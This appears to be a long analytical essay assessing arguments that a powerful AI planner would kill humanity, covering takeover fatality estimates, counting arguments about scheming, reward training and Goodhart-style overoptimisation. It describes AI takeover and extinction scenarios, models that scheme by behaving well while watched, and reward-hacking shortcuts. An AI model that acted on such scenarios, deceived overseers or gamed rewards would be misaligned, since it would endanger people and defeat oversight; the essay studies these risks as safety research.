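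One of Turner's readers thought the word "psychology" made AI sound too human. Turner invited other suggestions, then decided he liked the word. Another commenter argued that Turner's notion isn't really about how an AI makes decisions, because it even covers a rule against ever taking an action that a perfect oracle would judge unsafe, and such a rule doesn't specify what goes on inside the machine. On this reading, a "psychology" is just a probability distribution over ways of behaving, and Turner would have shown that nobody can say how likely a dangerous plan is without assuming some distribution. That is true, but it is no reason to think Bensinger's distribution gives the wrong answer.

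### The comparison with a gas

The commenter with the one-month deadline pressed this point by asking readers to imagine two equal containers of gas, connected by an open sliding door. If someone closes the door, one side will practically never hold more than 55% of the molecules. The basic explanation is that very few arrangements of the molecules are that uneven. A device could in principle track the molecules and move the door fast enough to let them through in only one direction, but this doesn't invalidate the explanation of what happens when an ordinary person closes an ordinary door.

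The commenter thought that counting programs might work in the same way. If most programs that lead to mind uploading also kill humanity, this could be a good first explanation of why a particular AI that achieved uploading would kill everyone, even though somebody could in principle have designed a different AI. The commenter took no firm position on whether this explanation is good, but showing that it isn't would take a better argument than the possibility of an AI that favours safe plans.

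Turner disagreed somewhat. Whatever the facts about programs, he objected to placing the problem in the space of programs rather than in how we generate distributions over them. He added that how much psychology matters depends on the task and its alignment tax, and suggested that they perhaps agreed about this. The commenter conceded that if such a program killed us, that would be an issue with how we had generated the distribution, but thought it might also be fair to call it an issue with the space of programs, as people do with the gas. The commenter thought the discussion had left open whether the two cases were really alike.

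The gas explanation works so well because the count is extremely lopsided. If each molecule is equally likely to be on either side, the chance of finding more than 55% of them on the left is about 14% for 100 molecules, one in 1,400 for 1,000 molecules, and one in $10^{23}$ for 10,000. A real container holds far more, so almost any ordinary way of closing the door gives the same result. Bensinger's claim would be equally secure if dangerous plans outweighed safe ones by so much that no reasonable change in the weights could reverse the result. But in the worked example, a different language or fewer variants was enough to reverse it, and nobody knows whether the real margin is small or enormous.

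A planner also differs from the person closing the door because it is supposed to be selective. Collisions mix the molecules until every arrangement is about equally likely, and the person has no influence over this. A planner that finds a working plan with 1,000 bits that must be right has found something a blind guess would hit about once in $10^{301}$ tries. In this respect, it is much more like the device that tracks molecules. Overcoming odds of 32 to 1 against safe plans would take only five more bits of selection.

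Some process still has to supply those five bits, however. A developer can check fairly easily whether an emulation runs, but checking whether a plan is safe before carrying it out is much harder. If Bensinger is right that machinery for selecting safe plans is too difficult to build in time, the count of plans could still be a reasonable guide to what happens, because the planner would select strongly for success but hardly at all for safety.

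### What reality fixes and what the planner fixes

Reality determines which plans would work, how likely each is to work and what side effects each would have, and therefore also the alignment tax. These facts are the same for every planner. If every plan that could produce an emulation within a month involved taking over the world's chip factories, even the kindest planner would have to miss the deadline or do something terrible.

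The weight each plan gets depends on the planner, including whether it favors shorter plans, how much weight it gives to a higher chance of success, and when it stops searching. One reader of Bensinger's list suggested asking a predictive AI how a human would achieve the goal, then following the plan it described. This would completely change the weights without changing which plans would work.

The world can also influence what kind of planner training produces. Training keeps whatever works on its tasks, so if dangerous methods work better on those tasks, training may favour planners that use them. The same shortage of safe plans could then shape both the AI and the plans available to it. This would bring Bensinger's conclusion closer to a fact about the world, but it needs evidence about training.

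Turner's conjecture is a better premise for Bensinger's argument than the claim that most successful plans are dangerous, because how many plans are dangerous matters very little when a planner pushes hard enough for success. To use the conjecture, Bensinger would need to show that the alignment tax on very hard goals is above zero and that the AI systems people build won't incur it.

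## Whether gathering resources and removing threats would kill people

An AI system could take control of the world's factories, or of the whole world, and still leave everybody alive. Bensinger thinks that a large enough plan would kill people, but he explains why in only one sentence of the list on MIRI's website. Soares (2023) defends this claim at more length in *But why would the AI kill us?*, assuming an AI that is completely indifferent to people and every other living thing.

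### Three routes to human deaths

A plan might use people, and whatever keeps them alive, as material. Soares points out that plants and animals contain a lot of energy. He recalls, without having checked, that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area. That would be useful to a machine confined to Earth but almost negligible to one that had surrounded the Sun with collectors (a Dyson sphere), because the Sun emits ten days' worth of Earth's sunlight in less than half a thousandth of a second. Soares answers that the AI could use both the Sun and the biosphere, and that an indifferent AI would do slightly better by doing so as long as the biosphere yields more energy than it takes to harvest.

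A plan might also kill people because they could interfere or build a rival superintelligence. Soares thinks killing them would be easier than watching them forever. How much easier depends on how far ahead the AI is. One commenter on his post argued that an advanced AI could assign several superintelligent police to every human, and that this wouldn't take much energy compared with what a human body uses.

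Finally, people might die as a side effect of industry. If the AI encloses the Sun, Earth freezes, even if the AI has no use for anything on Earth. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied to Soares that climate damage from very rapid industrial growth was more plausible and more important. By a rough calculation, if factories released as much heat as Earth absorbs from the Sun, the average temperature would rise from 15°C to nearly 70°C. The heat a planet radiates grows with the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so radiating twice as much heat requires a temperature $2^{1/4}$, or about 1.19, times as high.

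### The price of sparing people

Christiano mainly objected that Soares hadn't discussed quantities. He guessed that killing everyone would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. Most of what an AI would lose by sparing people would come from delay. Keeping Earth habitable might slow the AI's expansion by closer to a month than a year, and meanwhile a little more of the universe would move out of reach.

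A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. Christiano observes that people would spend much more than that on many causes, including the environment and gods they are fairly sure don't exist. An AI that cared even this much about people would keep them alive if nothing else were at stake. He sees no good reason to be confident that an AI would care less than this about the civilisation that built it.

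Soares replied that his post was only about indifferent AI, and that he didn't want to go deeply into whether a real AI would care a little. He finds it moderately likely that an AI would care slightly about something like humans, but he expects such an AI to build its own improved version of humans, which he counts as killing us.

### Why a low price is not a motive

Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, answers a cruder objection, that superintelligences will leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. Earth's radius is about $6.4\times10^6$ metres and its distance from the Sun about $1.5\times10^{11}$ metres, so the share of sunlight that it intercepts is

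$$\frac{\pi R^2}{4\pi d^2}=\frac{1}{4}\left(\frac{6.4\times10^{6}}{1.5\times10^{11}}\right)^2\approx4.5\times10^{-10}$$

or roughly one part in two billion. Leaving a gap in the Dyson sphere for Earth would cost the AI that share of its income. Yudkowsky compares this to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion. Arnault can easily afford it, but this gives him no reason to pay. Even if he handed out $77 at random until his money ran out, he would probably never get to any particular request, because there are far more possible uses for $77 than he has lots of $77.

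An AI spares people if it values their survival more than the resources it gives up by sparing them. Reducing the resources needed helps only if the AI places some value on their survival. Yudkowsky adds that if someone could make an AI care about people, the size of the solar system would hardly matter, since all human bodies together run on about 800 gigawatts, a fraction of the sunlight that falls on Earth.

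Trade wouldn't necessarily give an indifferent AI a reason to keep people alive. The law of comparative advantage shows that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, but it assumes that both countries go on existing. After cars arrived, many horses went to glue factories because their work was no longer worth their hay. An indifferent AI would keep people as trading partners only if it couldn't get more by using the same land and sunlight another way.

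This is a good answer to anyone who relies on the size of the solar system, but a weak one to Christiano, who agrees that the AI has to care at least slightly. He and Yudkowsky disagree about how likely it is to care.

### Takeover and extinction

Ryan Greenblatt estimates how likely these possibilities are in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), which he describes as low-effort notes on a very speculative topic. He defines *takeover* as AI systems that are acting flagrantly against their developers' intentions seizing effectively all power, other than through deals they largely honour. He defines *extinction* as the takeover causing the death of every human within 300 years, not counting people who agree to become emulations as dead. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) uses a looser standard, which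 includes events that kill almost everyone.

Greenblatt guesses that, if AI systems take over, there is about a 25% chance of extinction and about half of all people die on average. His figures for each cause are:

| Cause of death, given a takeover | Deaths | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% chance that a high fraction of people die | 15% |
| AI systems that want people dead, or changed beyond recognition | 8% chance of many deaths | 4% |
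| The takeover itself, if industry doesn't cause extinction | About 25% of people on average | 5% |

The figures for industry are based on a few guesses. Greenblatt gives an 85% chance that the AI systems would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, perhaps because they care a little themselves or expect someone else who cares, such as an alien civilisation, to reward them for it. He gives a 20% chance that a slight motive wouldn't be enough, perhaps because the AI is very impatient or several AIs are in an industrial race. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives about a 70% chance that people survive the expansion, which he raises slightly because the motive might be strong.

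One reader of the notes accepted much of this reasoning but couldn't put the chance of even slight concern above 10–15%. If that figure replaces 85%, the chance that industrial expansion alone would kill most people is about 90%. The estimate therefore depends mostly on the probability of slight concern, which nobody knows how to measure.

Whether an AI would spare people also depends on what kind of concern it has for them. In the LessWrong comments on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, a reader explained that someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of their fruit budget on apples. Suppose an AI controls a billion galaxies and would have to give up one of them to save Earth. If it adds up the value of everything it has, it will save Earth only if Earth is worth more to it than a whole galaxy. But if the value it gets from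 galaxies grows with the logarithm of their number, giving up one in a billion reduces that value by only about a billionth of a unit, so a very slight concern for Earth is enough for the AI to save it.

Greenblatt replied that he wasn't assuming diminishing returns of this sort. He meant an AI that would accept small losses to avoid killing people, and he noted that even fairly utilitarian humans probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. Another commenter thought that reserving a fixed share of one's resources for a minor concern was a human habit that a really advanced mind would be unlikely to keep. Neither had evidence from an AI close to that powerful.

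An AI's slight concern might also be for the wrong thing. *Niceness is unnatural* argues that human kindness depends on many details. A very different mind would probably fill in those details differently and end up with something people wouldn't recognise as kindness.

It is reasonable to guess that the plan behind Bensinger's button would be indifferent to people, since a short program that happens to produce an emulation needn't have learned anything from them. Christiano expects an AI to have some concern for people because they would have created it and it would have dealt with them. These reasons apply much more to a trained AI than to a random plan, so his objection weakens premise 4 more than premise 3.

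### When slight concern is not enough

An AI that cares slightly about people might give up a gain of one part in a billion to spare them, but it wouldn't accept a serious risk of losing a war. Christiano thinks conflict between powerful AI systems is the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. Expanding a couple of days faster makes little difference to AI systems as a whole, but it might get one of them a much larger share of everything, which would give that system a strong reason not to wait while people moved to safety. He also worries that weaker systems might carry out threats to make people back down, or might have no way to make sure people were harmless except by killing them. Overall, he thinks there is "more like a 50% than a 99% chance" that a takeover would kill billions.

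Greenblatt observes that human coups are often surprisingly bloodless, and that killing people early could provoke a stronger response. His critics reply that coup leaders want people to rule over, whereas an AI would not. But an AI would still need people for a while to run power stations and repair machines. Once robots can do that work, the AI loses its practical reason to keep workers alive. The danger is probably greatest if this happens while people can still fight back.

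Greenblatt doesn't think people should act very differently if the chance of extinction after a takeover is 10% instead of 90%. Even a takeover that spared everyone would leave humanity without control of its future. But a commenter on Soares's post objected that most people care more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who gets the distant galaxies. Telling them that death is nearly certain, if it isn't, would mislead them about what they care about most. The difference between takeover and extinction also matters for Bensinger's argument, because he concludes that everyone would die, and a plan can permanently remove people from power without killing them.

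### What one emulation would need

Most of these estimates concern AI systems that expand for as long as they can. But Bensinger's button only has to produce one working emulation, and it isn't obvious why that would require a planet's resources, let alone a star's.

The usual answer is that a planner can never be completely sure it has succeeded. Bostrom considered an AI told to make exactly one million paperclips. *Paperclips, broad and narrow scope goals* quotes his worry that such an AI might never stop, because its memories could always be false or it could have hallucinated the paperclips. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading guide to his book, makes the same point with a goal of only ten paperclips. Once the AI seems to have made them, it does better by checking again than by stopping. Soares (2017), in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, describes an enchanted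 broom told to fill a cauldron. Even when the broom is 99.9% sure the cauldron is full, it will look for a way to use any leftover resources to become surer.

Suppose a planner halves the chance that something is still wrong with the emulation each time it adds a data centre, so the chance of failure with $k$ data centres is $2^{-k}$. A planner that needs only a 99% chance of success stops at seven. Another planner maximises its chance of success minus a penalty of 0.01 percentage points per data centre. It stops at thirteen, because the thirteenth adds about 0.012 points and the fourteenth would add only about 0.006. Without the penalty, it would keep adding data centres indefinitely.

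A planner's remaining doubt about success leads to unlimited growth only when the planner maximises its chance of success and places no value on the resources it uses up. Even a very small penalty for using resources would stop that growth. But the penalty has to cover harm to other people, because a planner that counts only what it pays could save money by stealing its data centres.

Yudkowsky doubts that an easygoing planner would keep people safe for long. He writes that if an AI escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, its makers would call it a failure and build another. He also argues that being content with "good enough" is unstable, because a lazy AI could find that the easiest way to finish its work was to build an AI that wasn't lazy. This could happen, but it doesn't follow that it would. The same planner might also be satisfied with a plan to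 rent seven data centres, and which plan it adopts depends on how it searches.

Even a modest planner may become dangerous if its goal is hard to reach. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* gives the example of hunger, which is easy to satisfy and compatible with being a good person. Yet almost anyone would lie, cheat or steal if they had no other way to eat. Similarly, a planner that wants only a 99% chance of a working emulation may be harmless if ordinary methods can provide that. If they can't, it has the same reason as a maximiser to use other methods, at least until it reaches 99%.

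An AI has less reason to kill everyone if its goal has an end. An AI trying to make as many emulations as possible has to guard against rival superintelligences for as long as it exists, while one trying to make a single emulation only has to keep people from stopping it until the emulation runs, which it might do by avoiding notice. Killing eight billion people would be a large and risky project, and would add little to its chance of success unless people were very likely to interfere. But if the goal includes keeping the emulation running, anyone who could switch it off remains a threat.

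## Whether trained AI systems resemble random planners or human ones

If an AI's plans were drawn at random, we would expect it to be completely indifferent to people. Developers instead train AI systems, mostly on human writing. Premise 4 of Bensinger's argument holds that these systems will still resemble random planners more than they resemble a civilisation of brilliant humans.

His main reasons are that AI systems lack the machinery that human brains share, and that a system can predict people well without being like them.

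### How gradient descent picks a network

A neural network's behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called parameters. Training starts with more or less random values and measures the network's loss, a score of how badly it does on a set of examples. Gradient descent then repeatedly changes all the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. In a large network, an enormous number of parameter settings would do well on the examples. If training were equally likely to pick any of them, there would be a good case for calling the result random.

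Quintin Pope told Bensinger on Twitter that gradient descent does not do this. For example, suppose a network has two parameters, $a$ and $b$, and its loss is $(a+b-1)^2$, so the loss is zero whenever they add up to 1. Infinitely many pairs do, including 1 and 0, or 300 and −299. But if both parameters start at 0, gradient descent raises them together and always ends at 0.5 each, the solution nearest to its starting point. A commenter on Bensinger's list described this as a general tendency to reduce the loss while moving the parameters as little as possible, and thought that it strongly biased gradient descent toward simple solutions.

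Daniel Kokotajlo, who then worked at OpenAI, replied that the research Pope had linked to showed, at most, that gradient descent favours broad regions of good settings. Training would still be a random draw, but with different probabilities, and Pope would have to show that these made catastrophe less likely. The two-parameter network illustrates this too. Suppose its behaviour in some situation missing from the training examples depends on $a-b$, which gradient descent always sets to 0. The network is then safe every time if the safe value is 0, but unsafe every time if the safe value is 1.

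Pope answered that the pessimists still had to say how these weights differ from those of human learning. He added that learning biases also differ from person to person without giving people alien values. Split-brain patients, whose two hemispheres are largely disconnected, have a substantially different brain architecture from other people, yet they don't all end up wanting terrible things.

Kokotajlo then suggested that Bensinger reword the premise to say that human biology and culture give human plans some unusual properties. Artificial networks lack that biology and culture, so their plans should differ from human plans much more than human plans differ from each other. He thought the burden of proof was on anyone who concluded that things would probably be fine.

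This is a better premise, because somebody could check it and it doesn't rely on the word "random". But it supports less, since plans can be very unlike human ones without being dangerous. The argument still needs instrumental convergence to show that the plans are dangerous, and how strongly it shows this depends on the AI's goals and its chances of gaining power.

Another commenter pointed out that Bensinger's button favours short *plans*, whereas training favours simple *networks*, which then produce plans. A simple network can produce long and considerate plans. If it has learned that people usually ask before using someone else's equipment, it can include asking permission in thousands of plans without relearning it each time.

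### What human data supplies

Pope thinks training data shape a network's biases as much as its design does, and that networks trained on human data pick up human-like biases, at least to some extent. Elsewhere he has argued that how well developers can give a language model a tendency depends roughly on how much data demonstrates it. Human writing contains many examples of people keeping to a budget or dropping a plan because it would hurt somebody, but none of anyone building a fast whole-brain emulation. A model would have to assemble that project from smaller steps that people have demonstrated, such as designing an experiment or ordering a microscope. Even if every step were human-like, the overall plan could be unlike anything a person would do.

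One commenter went much further than Pope and called language models distillations of the parts of human brains that handle language. When asked, the commenter said real aliens would obviously be stranger than these models.

Bensinger's comparison with clouds is a fair warning against this. But unlike a weather model, a language model acts by predicting. If it predicts that a careful engineer would write a certain sentence next, it can write that sentence. Its plans can therefore be human-like even if it works in a completely different way inside. The internal difference matters once something other than prediction starts to determine what the model writes.

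### The argument from overfitting

Pope developed his objection with Nora Belrose, another AI researcher. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope 2024) disputes an argument about *scheming*, or pretending to share the developers' aims while planning to escape or gain power. The argument, set out in a report by Joe Carlsmith, is that an AI with almost any long-term goal could behave well in training so that it can pursue that goal later, while an honest AI needs fairly specific goals. There are therefore more ways to be a schemer, and other things being equal, training should be expected to produce one.

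Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would show that networks can't learn to add. In one experiment they cite, researchers trained a network on 992 of the 100 million possible four-digit addition problems. A function that gets all 992 right could give any of 19,999 answers to each of the others. The share of these functions that get even half of the other problems right is too small for standard mathematical software to calculate. Yet networks trained this way learn to solve addition problems they weren't trained on.

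Ordinary training finds good solutions even though bad ones are within reach. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to do almost perfectly on their training examples and no better than chance on new ones. These bad networks were often close neighbours of the good one that ordinary training found, which got 98.5% of new examples right. Belrose and Pope conclude that the number of possible schemers is no evidence of how likely training is to produce one, and they put the chance of scheming arising spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. Turner agreed in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024) that the counting argument provides practically no evidence. When a critic complained that the title of Belrose and Pope's piece overstated its conclusion, Belrose answered that people may reasonably say "no evidence" when the amount is negligible.

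Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, objected that they should have counted programs instead of functions. Only one straight line runs through a row of points, but a vast number of programs draw that line, because any program can be padded with dead code. Counted this way, simple patterns are the most common, so networks should generalise, as they do. This preserves the counting argument, but pessimists then have to show that bad goals still dominate once simplicity is taken into account.

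Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, thinks trained AI systems resemble random planners. He argues that "the goal is helpfulness" takes longer to write than "the goal is" followed by whatever happens to be in the computer's memory, and that almost anything there would be a bad goal. Belrose and Pope would deny that a trained network has a separate slot for a goal. In their view, an AI learns many habits that different situations trigger, and its "goal" is a summary of those habits.

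A better objection, from Byrnes, is that good results on new problems are strong evidence against overfitting but not against scheming. A network that has only memorised its examples fails on new ones, but a capable schemer gets those right too, because passing tests serves its purpose. The objection applies only to systems that understand their situation well enough to deceive people, and Byrnes accepts that the counting argument would add very little if scheming were unlikely for some other reason.

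*Counting arguments in AI safety*, a post from May 2026, takes a more moderate position. It compares training with evolution. Only a tiny fraction of the DNA that would produce an animal at least as clever as a mouse would give it legs, but evolution can easily favour legs. Nobody knows whether sparing people is as easy to select for. In reply to a commenter, the author granted that counting provides some evidence, but less of it the further the count is from how developers actually train AI. That seems right, and it makes the details of training more important than the count itself.

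### Prediction and reward

The most important detail is that developers now train language models in two quite different ways. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) sets out both objectives. In the first, the model learns to predict text, one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time:

$$J_{\text{predict}}(\theta)=\sum_{t}\log P(x_t\mid x_0,\dots,x_{t-1};\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters and $x_t$ for the token that actually came next. The model does well if it finds likely what a person really wrote. The second is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards:

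$$J_{\text{reward}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[r(o,a)\big]$$

The model writes its own attempt, a program marks it against the correct answer, and training raises the average mark. The mark doesn't depend on how a person would have solved the problem. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes a version in which every token of an attempt gets the same mark, for instance +1 if the answer is correct and −1 if it isn't. A dishonest shortcut then earns as much credit as sound reasoning if both end in the right answer.

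A reader of Bensinger's list suggested asking an AI how a human would reach a goal, and then following that plan. This suggestion relies on the first kind of training. An AI with a lot of the second kind may no longer answer as a human would.

How much it changes depends partly on whether developers penalise it for drifting away from the model they started with. Belrose and Pope point out that reward training with such a penalty is a form of Bayesian updating, in which the original model supplies the starting probabilities and the reward acts as evidence. If the original model gives plan $y$ the probability $\pi_0(y)$, the ideal result of training is

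$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{\sum_{z}\pi_0(z)\,e^{r(z)/\beta}}$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty and the sum covers all possible plans. Suppose the reward is 1 for any plan that works and 0 for any that doesn't. Every working plan then gets the same boost, so the working plans keep the proportions they had in the original model. With a very weak penalty, almost nothing else is left. The trained model then behaves much like Bensinger's button, which also draws from the successful plans, except that human writing sets the weights and length doesn't.

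This is good news for moderately hard goals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the original model proposes seizing other people's computers in one plan out of a million, that this always works, and that all its other plans are ordinary. If one ordinary plan in ten works, seizures make up about one in 100,000 of the successful plans. But if only one ordinary plan in ten million works, they make up 91%. Human-like weights therefore protect people as long as human-like methods have a decent chance of success. Bensinger uses whole-brain emulation as his example because ordinary methods don't seem likely to produce it soon.

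That is probably the best case for premise 4. It doesn't require gradient descent to be random, but it does require training to reward only success, and developers can also penalize harmful plans when they notice them. A model also can't learn from a success it never reaches, so a training run would typically need about a million attempts to produce the first seizure.

### What reward training does to language models

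Without the penalty, the formula no longer applies, and any mixture of working plans earns full reward. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) reports that reward training can then concentrate much of a model's probability on single outputs, whereas people solving the same problem would usually produce a range of answers. This narrowing could make a model safer than the writing it learned from if the favoured output is a decent human method, or much less safe if it is a trick. The paper also notes that rewarding only correctness encourages a model to guess when unsure, because admitting doubt earns nothing.

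*Right in the Right Way* (2026) tries to keep the benefits of both kinds of training. It rewards correct answers while holding the model's responses close to human demonstrations. The second requirement would have little point if rewards alone preserved human-like behaviour.

It is less clear whether rewards teach a model new methods or mainly select methods it already had. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) reports that studies have found that large-scale training of this kind makes models reason at greater length and substantially improves their performance on complex problems. But Byrnes cites three papers from 2025 that play down the role of reward training, and he thinks language models still get almost all their abilities from prediction. One of his readers objected that reward training makes up a growing share of training,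 so such findings may not stay true for long.

Both could be right about what they measure. If a model used to find a certain solution once in a thousand attempts and now finds it every time, its users will see a big improvement even though the solution isn't new. This matters for Bensinger's argument because a model that only selects among old methods stays closer to human planning than one that invents its own. But the example of the seized computers shows that selection alone can make a model dangerous.

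### Byrnes's dilemma

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes (2026) argues that artificial superintelligence (ASI) would by default lie, steal and kill whenever that served its ends. He agrees that such ruthlessness would be a strange thing to expect of a random object, which is more likely to be a clod of dirt. His argument instead starts from the AI's competence. An AI that founds companies or invents new sciences can't be choosing its actions at random, so something must explain how it finds actions that work.

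Byrnes thinks only two explanations for how an AI chooses effective actions work in practice. It may imitate people who know what to do, or it may search for actions that will achieve its goals, which he calls consequentialism. An AI that imitates people isn't ruthless by default, because most of the people it imitates aren't, but one that searches is, because it uses any means available unless its programmers prevent it. He says nobody yet knows how to do that reliably.

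He thinks people will end up facing ruthless superintelligence whether or not language models get far beyond human knowledge, unless somebody invents a way to avoid it. If the models go on getting their powers from imitation, which he expects, they will never get far beyond what people have written, and developers will eventually build some other kind of AI that does. If somebody finds a way to take language models far beyond human knowledge, the extra power will have to come from consequentialism.

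In the comments, Byrnes defends this with a thought experiment in which millions of language models are sealed in a box with a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. He asks whether they could make the kind of progress that humans have made since 30,000 BC. He argues that they would have to keep updating their parameters with new ideas, and that some process would have to select which ideas to keep. Unless that process tested ideas against results, errors would pile up. Over the centuries, these updates would dilute whatever the models had learned from people. If each century added as much training as the models had at the start, the original training would make up 1% of the total after 99 centuries.

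One commenter replied that developers could keep training the models' character throughout. If character training made up 5% of every update, its share would never fall below 5%, however long the box stayed shut. The commenter also thought that models might interpret new experiences through their existing values, as people do. The commenter added that people learn a lot from surprises, and that this kind of learning is neither imitation nor a dangerous pursuit of results.

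Another commenter pointed to humans, who have pursued results for thousands of years and mostly aren't ruthless, because they have social instincts. A model that imitated people well enough might acquire something like those instincts and keep them as it learned. Byrnes answered that language models are good at imitating a person at one moment but bad at imitating how the person changes. In his view, a model can write like a student before or after a month of learning category theory, but it wouldn't learn how to develop a new field from a thousand such students.

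OpenAI's mathematical manuscripts are some evidence against that view, since the correct ones go beyond what people had written. But solving problems that mathematicians have already posed is a smaller achievement than building new fields for centuries without help, and we can't tell from the proofs how the model learned to find them.

Byrnes's two explanations can also apply together. In reward training with a penalty for drift, the AI draws its plans from human writing and training selects among them by their results, so the outcome depends on how much selection is needed. His argument is strongest for an AI that must keep learning by itself for a very long time. Bensinger's goal is a single invention, which might need far less learning of this kind.

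### Evidence that would settle the premise

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that people who predict catastrophe have no standard argument to answer. They wrote for their own AI company, Mechanize, so they have an interest in the matter. Still, the complaint partly fits premise 4 as Bensinger first stated it, because "more like a random plan" doesn't specify what to look for. Kokotajlo's and Byrnes's versions are easier to test.

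Researchers could give a model the same tasks before and after reward training, choosing tasks with both ordinary and harmful solutions, and compare the share of successes that are harmful. If that share stayed the same, rewards would only be selecting among plans that human writing had already made likely. If it rose, reward training would be adding a preference for harmful solutions. The model would need many attempts before reward training, but the number is feasible, since a solution it finds once in a thousand attempts has about a 95% chance of turning up within 3,000.

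They could also give the same reward training to two models of similar ability, only one of which had been trained on human writing. Pope's view implies that the model trained on human writing should plan much more like a person on tasks new to both. If the two planned alike, Bensinger would have good evidence that human data make little lasting difference.

The most useful experiment would make the tasks gradually harder, so that ordinary methods worked less and less often. If a model kept refusing harmful methods even when nothing else worked, it would have learned something more robust than a habit of doing what people usually do. But a capable model that was scheming could refuse for as long as it thought someone was watching, so researchers would also need evidence about the model's internal workings.

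Nobody can include fast whole-brain emulation in such a series, and extrapolating from easier tasks could be misleading. With the numbers used earlier, seizing computers accounts for only 1% of successful plans when one ordinary plan in 10,000 works, but half of them when one in a million works.

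## How strong optimisation produces unintended outcomes

Nobody can test a million plans for whole-brain emulation by carrying them out, so anyone searching for a good one has to rely on a proxy. This is a measurable stand-in for what people want, such as a score from a model that predicts which plans they would prefer. Any such score will overrate some plans. A planner that looks at only ten plans will seldom come across a badly overrated one, but a planner that keeps the highest-scoring plan out of a million may well pick it because the proxy overrates it.

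This problem is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in the 1970s that statistical patterns tend to break down once somebody relies on them for control. It is usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

### Four ways a proxy can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, which often occur together:

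- *Regressional.* The proxy is partly noise, so choosing a high score also selects for noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone. The tallest candidate is probably good, but probably not the best.
- *Extremal.* Selection pushes things into a range where the old relationship no longer holds. More fertiliser usually means a bigger harvest, but fifty times the normal dose kills the crop.
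- *Causal.* Someone acts on the proxy in a way that breaks its connection with the goal. A nurse who puts ice on a thermometer lowers the reading but not the fever.
- *Adversarial.* Someone with different aims games the proxy. In French-colonial Hanoi, according to *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018), officials paid a bounty for rat tails, so rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats to breed.

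*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that "adversarial" covers too much and that the regressional form doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. The second complaint matters here, because regressional error alone needn't make anything worse. Suppose a plan's score is its true quality plus independent noise, both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), and both average zero. The expected quality of a plan with score $s$ is then

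$$\mathbb{E}[\text{quality}\mid \text{score}=s]=s\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

where Var is the variance, a measure of spread. If the variances are equal, half of any high score is real. The best of 1,000 plans scores about 4.6 on average (in standard deviations of quality), and its true quality is about 2.3. People who trusted the score would be disappointed, but stricter selection would still get them a better plan. For true quality to fall as selection gets stricter, something else has to go wrong.

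### How far selection moves the outcome

In *best-of-n selection*, an AI writes $n$ answers to the same request, a proxy scores them, and the developer uses the one with the highest score. To measure how strong this selection is, give each possible answer a rank $u$ between 0 and 1, equal to the share of ordinary answers that score lower. An ordinary answer is equally likely to have any rank, while the best of $n$ has a probability density of $nu^{n-1}$, which is concentrated near 1. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two:

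$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\ln\!\big(nu^{n-1}\big)\,du=\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

This distance is measured in *nats*, each about 1.44 bits, so it is closely related to Yudkowsky's optimisation power. The best of 1,000 answers is about 5.9 nats (8.5 bits) from an ordinary answer. Taking the best of a million requires generating a thousand times as many answers but adds only another 6.9 nats.

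### The experiment of Gao, Schulman and Hilton

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the founding experiment on how true quality changes under optimisation pressure. Measuring true quality with human judges would have taken a huge number of ratings, so the researchers used a language model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of humans. It compared pairs of answers to written instructions, and 90,000 of these comparisons were used to train smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The researchers then selected answers that a proxy scored highly, or trained a model to produce them, and scored those answers with the gold model.

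They write $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence and set the starting model's average gold score to zero. For best-of-n selection and for reinforcement learning, the gold scores fit these curves:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The constant $\alpha$ reflects how much selection helps at first, and $\beta$ reflects how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that gain. Their values differ between the two methods. With both methods, the gold score rises and then falls, while the proxy score keeps rising.

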